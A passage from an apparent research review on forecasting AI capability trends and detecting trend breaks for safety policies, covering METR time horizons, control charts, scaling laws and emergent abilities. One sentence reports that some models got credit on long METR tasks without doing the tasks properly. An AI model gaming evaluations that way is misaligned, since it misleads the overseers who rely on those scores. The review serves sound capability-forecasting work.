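The results for hacking alone are different. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. This matters more for a safety policy than the general index does, because thresholds concern particular dangerous abilities, and a seven-month jump in one of them can almost disappear in an average over many benchmarks.

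Some evidence for a new slope came in November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's finding that AECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. A single large jump could also double one year's average growth rate, so the finding doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

### What the scales leave uncertain

All these results depend on the choice of scale. A trend that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so changing the scale can change the forecast of when a model will cross a threshold, though not the day it does so.

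A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

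If anything, this objection makes the acceleration look larger. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the longest time horizon went from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The doublings that followed were harder but came faster.

The human times are uncertain as well. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, and it used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that lacked valid measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the current pace. Such an error need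 not change a conclusion that the trend broke, but it could cause a policy that triggers at a particular horizon to act five months too early or too late.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, the engineers' times on those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Running out of hard tasks

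Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged set from January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. When METR (2026) introduced it, just 14 of the original 33 models had updated estimates.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, and she added a few hours in case progress had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

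She did not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. Opus 4.6 could have been hardly better than its predecessor, at the bottom of that range, or already past the 40-hour threshold used in the earlier examples, at the top. Metavert adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, because some models obtained the score without doing the task properly. METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. So analysts had the least reliable measurements when they most wanted to know whether the slope had changed again.

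The choice of benchmarks can distort a trend even when there are enough hard tasks. Benchmark developers usually want a test that separates the best current models and is cheap to score. Since 2024, these preferences have favoured the kinds of tasks that reasoning models are trained on. An index made from such benchmarks could rise faster partly because they increasingly test what models are good at. The ECI's statistical model corrects for benchmark difficulty, but it can't correct for skills that hardly any benchmark covers.

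### Coding, mathematics and everything else

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's April study mostly cover programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply in both because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and warn in the full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities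 were still improving exponentially.

METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at evaluation design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to what METR calls "borderline above the bar". But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

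*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a sharper objection. It compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

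The 33-fold gap is a difference in level, which would not by itself show that the trend is wrong. Part of it may come from converting ECI scores into horizons longer than METR can measure well. The slower growth is a more serious problem for the extrapolations, but it covers only four months. If it continues, a policy on automated AI research that relies on benchmark trends will trigger too early.

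Even if policies on biological weapons act too early, policies on hacking may not. An attack on a computer either works or fails, so developers can train and test hacking in much the same way as ordinary programming, and the fast trend may be a reasonable guide. Advice on making a biological weapon can only be checked by carrying out slow experiments.

### Why progress might slow down

One argument for a slowdown is that the speed-up may have come from increases in reinforcement learning that can't continue at the same rate. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, while a slide from xAI implied 100% for Grok 4. Starting from 10%, a developer can increase reinforcement learning tenfold and not quite double its total compute, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining run. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from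 2 to 11 times the pretraining run. Once reinforcement learning is a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. If the faster trend depended on increases that added little to total compute, progress should fall back towards the older rate. People who accept this argument expected the change in 2026 or 2027.

Total compute also has limits. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip supply as the tightest constraints. Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year from there, as it was growing at the time of the study, runs would reach the limit around the end of 2029.

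Money may run out at a similar time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost about $80 billion by 2032 and about $88 trillion by 2040, which is close to the world's yearly output. Spending growth must therefore slow at some point, though investors could stop funding larger runs long before costs reach that level.

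Data is a weaker constraint than it seemed a few years ago. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. But in reinforcement learning, models produce much of their own training data by attempting tasks, so developers are limited more by the supply of good tasks that can be scored reliably. A shortage of such tasks would slow progress most in the areas where it is already slower.

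None of these limits would necessarily stop progress. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, fourfold from more compute and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. If compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 2.5-fold a year, about 40% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 129 days to almost eleven months. The slowdown could be worse, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, and researchers need compute to test new ideas.

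Research may also become harder. Cotra explains that each improvement in efficiency takes more work to find than the last, so a company must keep increasing its research effort just to maintain its pace. Companies used to do this by hiring. A faster pace requires effort to grow faster than hiring allows, so the pace will drop again unless AI systems keep adding more. Cotra thinks they may add enough to accelerate progress further.

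The public data show no clear slowdown yet. In Epoch AI's September analysis, no model released in the nine weeks after Claude Fable 5 beat its score, and by mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. But developers had once gone 15 weeks without a new record, between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the faster trend continued. The record was also within the 90% range for the next leading model, 161.2 to 169.9. That range spans about seven months of progress, so a real slowdown could have begun in June without being visible by August.

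## How soon can a trend break be detected or forecast?

Analysts were slow to recognise the speed-up of 2024. Eleven months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 was "probably somewhat faster than the historical rate", but not much faster. Epoch AI's two-line fit used data up to December 2025, 15 months after the release. A developer that needed six months to prepare a safeguard and waited for either analysis would have started far too late. Some of this delay is unavoidable because the scores are noisy.

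### Tests for a break in past data

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. To find out whether the release of reasoning models changed a trend, an analyst fits one line to all the scores, another to the scores before the release and a third to those after it. Let S be the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ the sums around the two shorter lines, and n the number of scores. The test statistic is

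F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

The numerator is the improvement from using two lines, divided by the two extra parameters (a second starting level and a second slope). The denominator measures the remaining noise. With 24 scores, S = 400 and S₁ + S₂ = 180, F is 110/9, or about 12. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 3.5 only 5% of the time, so a single line describes these scores poorly.

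The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores. Testing 20 unrelated dates would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large the biggest F must be to count as significant when the analyst has searched all the dates. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks in 1998. In their step-by-step version, the analyst finds the best single break, splits the series there, and searches each part again until no part contains a significant break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviewed these methods and used them to find a break in US manufacturing productivity in the mid-1990s.

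Such searches are unreliable near the end of a series, because a line through the last few points can have almost any slope. Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the data. In a four-year series of AI scores, this rules out the latest seven months, which is longer than the lead time in the earlier examples. Searching closer to the end produces more false alarms. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 54 years of monthly data with no break. A search designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time did so 5.9% of the time with the usual exclusion, and 8.6% of the time when it excluded only 5% at each end. With ten years of data, the rate was about 9% even with 20% excluded.

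In 2003, Andrews proposed a separate test for recent breaks. It checks whether the latest deviations from the old trend are unusually large. Van Norden estimated how quickly the test would detect a change in the growth of Canadian output per worker, which had been 1.4% a year. If growth doubled, the test would have an even chance of detecting the change after about a year and a half. If growth rose by only half, this would take about five years. The test can also give a positive result when the trend hasn't changed but the data have become noisier.

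Revisions to the data can create or remove a break. Evidence of a change in Canadian productivity growth in early 1999 disappeared when statisticians revised the GDP figures in May 2002. AI indices have a similar problem. According to Globaia, an organisation that publishes charts of global trends, Epoch AI refits the whole ECI when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

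Economists were also slow to recognise the acceleration of US productivity that they now date to the mid-1990s. Van Norden reports that professional forecasters hardly changed their long-run estimates until 1999. A later model estimates the probability that the economy is in a fast or a slow state, but its estimates for the same period can change greatly. In September 2006, it estimated a probability of well under 10% that the US had been in the slow state in early 2006. By December 2008, the estimate for the same quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%.

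### Monitoring scores as they arrive

A developer doesn't need to date a break precisely. It needs an alarm soon after one happens. Factories use control charts for this purpose, and one of them, the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations that would mean little on their own:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here y is the distance of the latest score above the old trend, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the error in one score). The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and C resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for scores below the trend. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of that size, the chart then has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false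 alarms.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports that with k = ½ and h = 5 the chart gives a false alarm every 465 observations on average. The chart takes an average of 10.4 observations to detect a lasting shift of one standard error, and 38 to detect a shift of half a standard error. A simpler rule, which gives an alarm when a single observation is more than three standard errors from the old average, takes 44 and 155 observations for the same shifts. The simpler rule is slightly faster for a shift of three standard errors.

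These figures are for a one-off shift, whereas a slope change moves scores steadily further from the old line. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and a new model appears every two months. If the slope then doubles, the gap between the scores and the old line grows by 2.5 points with each release. The gap reaches 6 points, or two standard errors, after 4.8 months. The release in month four is only 5 points above the old line, so the release in month six, at 7.5 points, is the first to show the break.

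The table compares this rule with three others. The detection months are for scores that follow the new trend exactly, and the last column counts false alarms in both directions.

| Alarm rule | Slope doubles | Slope rises by half | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score two standard errors from the line | Month 6 | Month 10 | 3.7 years |
| One score three standard errors from the line | Month 8 | Month 16 | 62 years |
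| CUSUM with h = 3 | Month 6 | Month 10 | About 10 years |
| CUSUM with h = 5 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 78 years |

A stricter CUSUM limit delays the alarm by two months and makes false alarms about eight times rarer. The looser limit gives one false alarm every ten years for each ability monitored, so a developer that monitored 20 separate abilities would get one every six months. With the stricter limit, it would get one about every four years.

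Noise also makes the month of detection uncertain. Under the two-standard-error rule, the chance of an alarm is 45% by month four after the slope doubles and 83% by month six. All these figures assume that the developer knows the old trend exactly. If it estimated that trend from twelve earlier releases, the uncertainty in the estimate would raise the two-standard-error limit for month six to about 7.6 points. The 7.5-point deviation would then fall just short of that limit, and the alarm would come in month eight.

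As with Claude Mythos Preview, a developer can't tell from the first high score whether the trend jumped once or became steeper. If it jumped once by 7.5 points in month six, the next release would score only 2.5 points less than if the slope had doubled, and the difference wouldn't exceed two standard errors until month twelve. A developer that waits to find out which break occurred therefore doubles its delay.

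Even an alarm in month six may be late. If the developer starts work on the safeguard then and needs six months to finish, the index will be 15 points above the old trend line by the time the safeguard is ready in month twelve. The developer would therefore need 15 points of room beyond its usual safety margin, which is a full year's progress at the old rate.

A developer that has reason to suspect a break, for instance after adopting a new training method, can shorten the delay by starting C at half the limit instead of zero. For a one-standard-error shift that is present from the start, this reduces the average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.35, but false alarms come every 430 observations instead of every 465.

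### How uncertain is an unbroken trend?

A forecast could give more warning than detection, but even a trend that doesn't break is hard to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the falling cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In this model, y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock. Because the model is a random walk, every shock moves all later values, so the errors accumulate. If costs instead followed a fixed line with noise around it, an unusually good year would have no effect on the next.

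To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest value and added τ times the average change over the past m years. If K is the estimated size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the last bracket, τ comes from new shocks and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The factor in front corrects for estimating K from a short record. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5K one year ahead and 4.5K five years ahead. With 16, these fall to 1.1K and 2.8K.

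They tested the formula by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates in the records of 53 technologies, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A version of the formula in which a shock in one year partly carries over into the next fitted well.

A developer can use this model to set a safety margin. Suppose its index rises 15 points a year, K is 4 points, it has five years of data, and its safeguard takes a year to put in place. A 15-point margin would give it only an even chance of being in time. Under the basic formula, it needs a margin of about 24 points to have only a 5% chance that the score is over the threshold at the end of the year. More than a third of that margin covers uncertainty that exists even if the trend doesn't break.

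Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but their data contained several, so the measured errors include their effects. They concluded that breaks were not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. Their choice of technologies may have favored this conclusion, because they dropped 13 of the original 66 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. This could exclude a technology that had improved for years and then stalled. They also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Technologies that improved by 0.1 a year in logarithmic units had typical shocks of about 0.1, while those that improved by 0.5 had shocks of about 0.4. AI is one of the fastest-improving technologies, so its shocks are probably large too.

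### Forecasting after a break

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in the 1990s that the worst forecasting failures usually come from shifts in the average level or trend of a series. After such a shift, a model fitted to old data keeps making errors in the same direction because it still follows the old line. One remedy is an intercept correction, which adds the latest error to every future forecast. This solves the problem after a level shift, but it helps less after the doubling of the slope described above. In month six of that example, the latest score is 7.5 points above the old line, so the forecaster raises the whole line by 7.5 points. The forecast for a year later is then 15 points too low instead of 22.5. The correction also carries any noise in the latest score into all the forecasts.

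The forecaster could instead estimate a new slope from recent scores alone, but half a year of data gives a poor estimate. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some data from before the break can be better. The old data bias the estimate towards the old rate but reduce the noise. The table applies this to month six of the same example, when the true slope is 30 points a year. The total error combines the bias and the noise.

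| Scores used | Average estimate of the slope | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months, all since the break | 30 points a year | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Last 8 months | 27 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Last 12 months | 22.5 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

Two extra months of old data reduce the total error by a fifth, and four more months cancel the benefit. A forecaster who doesn't know the date of the break can't find the best window exactly and may do better averaging forecasts from several windows. Farmer and Lafond got smaller errors from longer records, up to the 16 years they tested, but the technologies they studied changed pace less abruptly than AI has. A slope error of 6 or 8 points a year is tolerable for a safety policy with a six-month lead time, but over two years it grows to 13 to 16 points, about a year's progress at the old rate.

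### A yearly probability of a break

A forecaster can also allow for a break that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a model is 30 points below a threshold and improves by 15 points a year, so it will cross in two years if the trend holds. The developer needs twelve months to build a safeguard and is considering waiting six months to start. If the trend holds, the safeguard would still be ready six months before the model crosses the threshold.

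Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rate will double within the next year. If it doubles in month 12, the model gains 15 points before the break and another 15 in the following six months, crossing the threshold in month 18. If it doubles sooner, the model crosses earlier. Waiting therefore carries a 20% chance that the safeguard will be late. This exceeds the limits of 0.7% and 7% that the earlier cost-loss rule set in two of its cases, so in either case the developer should start now, although a forecast based only on the most likely trend would have led it to wait.

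The 20% is hard to justify. METR's time-horizon series covers about seven years, from 2019, and contains one clear break, in 2024. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from few cases by adding one to the number of breaks and two to the number of years, which gives 2/9, or 22% a year. But the 90% range is 5% to 47%. The rule also assumes that a break is equally likely in every year, so the figure would be too low if AI systems were starting to speed up AI research.

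Such a wide range is good enough for some decisions. With a limit of 0.7%, the developer should start now even if the true probability is 5%. But if the limit is 7%, the decision depends on where in the range the true probability lies, and one past break isn't enough to determine that.

### Warnings from the inputs

Forecasts that model a cause of progress can differ little from forecasts based on time alone. Wright's law, for example, says that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total quantity ever produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from time alone and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Total production often grows exponentially over time, so the two methods extend much the same line. Similarly, if compute has grown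 steadily, a developer should not treat a forecast from compute as an independent check on a forecast from dates.

An input is more useful when an analyst can estimate how much of it is left, as the chip industry did with the work per clock tick. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They expected growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would slow progress, leaving aside any contribution from AI to research. But that contribution grew. By November, METR had found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, and Globaia reports that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The warning about compute and staff may still prove correct, but a developer that had reduced its safety margin because of it would have made a mistake.

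### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025), on whether automated AI research would speed up progress. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year during the two-year period.

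The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that a large acceleration was most likely in post-training, which improves a model after its first stage of training, and unlikely in the supply of computation. On the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18% and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. Assuming good results on day-long research tasks made little difference to the estimates, partly because many participants already expected such results by 2027.

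The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. In the cost-loss rule, the groups disagree more about H, the loss that a safeguard prevents, than about p. A trigger based on measured acceleration would therefore not settle their dispute over how much to spend when it fires.

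These medians should not be given much weight because they come from only eighteen people. The experts were not representative of the field, some participants seem to have understood the questions differently, and on several questions their answers differed by factors of thousands or more. No one can score the main forecast yet, because METR's finding at Anthropic falls short of a threefold acceleration and the forecast period runs to the end of 2028.

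The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published estimates often enough to show how they have changed. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

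The estimates moved the other way in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland had reduced their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better models and more evidence.

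The report on Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance of reaching that point before 2029.

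One surprise at 4% doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since outcomes given a 4% chance should happen about once in every 25 cases. But this surprise concerned the early effect of AI on research, and the group had lowered its estimate of that effect in December. The authors looked for the error in their model and reached no firm conclusion. Most of the new information came from one assessment of one company, based on confidential data, so forecasters who followed only public trends could not have seen it.

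The new forecasts also depend on what kind of break has occurred, and current data can't distinguish the possibilities. According to Globaia, if the speed-up was a one-time change and the new pace continues, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, Globaia's model gives four to five years. Cotra's most dramatic extrapolation, superintelligence within a year, is also conditional on the acceleration compounding.

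### Which methods can serve as a trigger?

A trigger needs a result that arrives soon enough for the safeguard to help and that two people with the same data would read the same way. A CUSUM chart can work if the developer fixes the old trend, the allowance and the limit in advance. The developer must also keep using the version of the index it started with, because a revision could cause or cancel an alarm. The Chow test can work if the developer names the break date beforehand, for example the date it introduces a new training method. Andrews' test for recent breaks is also suitable, though an increase in noise alone may set it off. A search over unknown break dates gives its answer too late for a trigger and is better suited to a yearly check of whether the assumed rate of progress is still right.

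The random-walk model sets the safety margin for a stated risk, and a score outside its 95% range can serve as an alarm. The range has to come from forecasts made before the score arrived, because refitting the model afterwards would widen the range and make the score look less unusual.

Break probabilities, models of inputs and expert forecasts mainly widen the stated uncertainty. They can justify starting an inexpensive safeguard early, but they make poor automatic triggers. For example, a rule triggered by a probability above 10% of a threefold acceleration would have taken effect in August 2025 if the developer had asked the experts, but not if it had asked the superforecasters. A forecast of slower progress is an even weaker reason to relax a margin, since the AI Futures Project made one in December 2025 and had to reverse it within a year.

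## Can a model's dangerous capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

A developer about to train a model has more information than the trend in past scores. It knows how much compute it will use, and it can test smaller models that it trained in the same way. To forecast danger, it has to predict the model's training loss from the compute, then its benchmark scores from the loss or from other models' scores, and finally the harm people could do with it from the benchmark scores. Developers can predict loss well and some benchmark scores fairly well, but there is hardly any evidence on how well benchmark scores predict harm.

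### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that this loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and compute grow, over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

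L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that more compute can't lower, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their data. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor is a straight line with slope −α. The exponent α is usually small. If it were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove only 11% of the loss above the floor. The slope also differs between training set-ups, so a law fitted to some models may not hold for others.

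The best-known forecast of a large model's loss from smaller models is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss with high accuracy by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a model's loss doesn't show whether it could plan a cyberattack.

OpenAI therefore also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that solve a problem. On this measure, a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 counts as much as any other tenfold rise, although it would hardly change the average pass rate. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training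 ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method required every smaller model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, so it could not be used to predict a dangerous capability that no model has yet. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extrapolating the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

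### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the reason. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much compute, so the failure of every earlier model had been weak evidence about the next one.

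Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The table applies this to five invented models and a ten-step task.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Average successes in 20 attempts |
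|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.3% | 0.05 |
| B | 65% | 1.3% | 0.3 |
| C | 75% | 5.6% | 1.1 |
| D | 85% | 20% | 3.9 |
| E | 95% | 60% | 12 |

Accuracy per step rises by ten percentage points from each model to the next. A tester who counts only completed tasks would probably see no successes from A and B, about one from C, four from D and twelve from E. If this tester had only the first four models and assumed that the last gain would repeat, they would forecast a 34% success rate for E. A tester who had measured single steps would have predicted 95% accuracy per step and therefore a 60% success rate on the task.

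Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead of by fully correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. With larger test sets, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

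Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They showed that loss on six emergent tasks was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues used a smooth measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first gets an average score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75, although both ignore the questions. *Emergent Abilities in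 Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes that the jumps vanish under other measures, and lists tasks where they remain, such as modular arithmetic.

Chance can also cause jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting values of the weights. On some tasks, a model of a given size either succeeded or failed almost completely, depending on the seed, and the share of successful seeds changed smoothly with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sudden gains at random times within training runs, using models of 14 to 410 million parameters and ten runs for each size. If an ability appears in 30% of runs, three test runs will all miss it about a third of the time. A developer can't afford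 ten copies of its largest training run, so even a perfect forecast for that run may be only a probability.

A jump matters for a safety policy even if it comes from how the test is scored, because the danger usually depends on completing the whole task. In the table, the chance of completing the task triples between D and E whichever way the tester measures it. The lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that a developer can predict the jump by measuring success on each step.

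### From loss to a benchmark score

Model performance is hard to forecast even on questions with a single correct answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute at successive stages of scoring. On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when they compared this probability with those of the wrong options, and fell further when they recorded only whether the answer was right.

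Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because training also changes the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, but it gets the question wrong.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small choices in the setup also mattered. Scores on one commonsense test followed a smooth curve in one study but an irregular one in a second study that differed in details such as the number of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better techniques may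 solve some of these problems.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend a model's accuracy curve. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve. The method needs scores from earlier in the same training run, so it can give a warning only after training has begun.

Loss still helps predict abilities when the training methods are similar. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to know in advance. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes large differences between models with similar pretraining compute, because post-training draws out abilities that pretraining left hidden. A forecast based on pretraining loss would therefore have missed much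 of the gain from reasoning models.

### Forecasts from other models' scores

Another approach starts from the scores of many existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used two equations:

S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + a)

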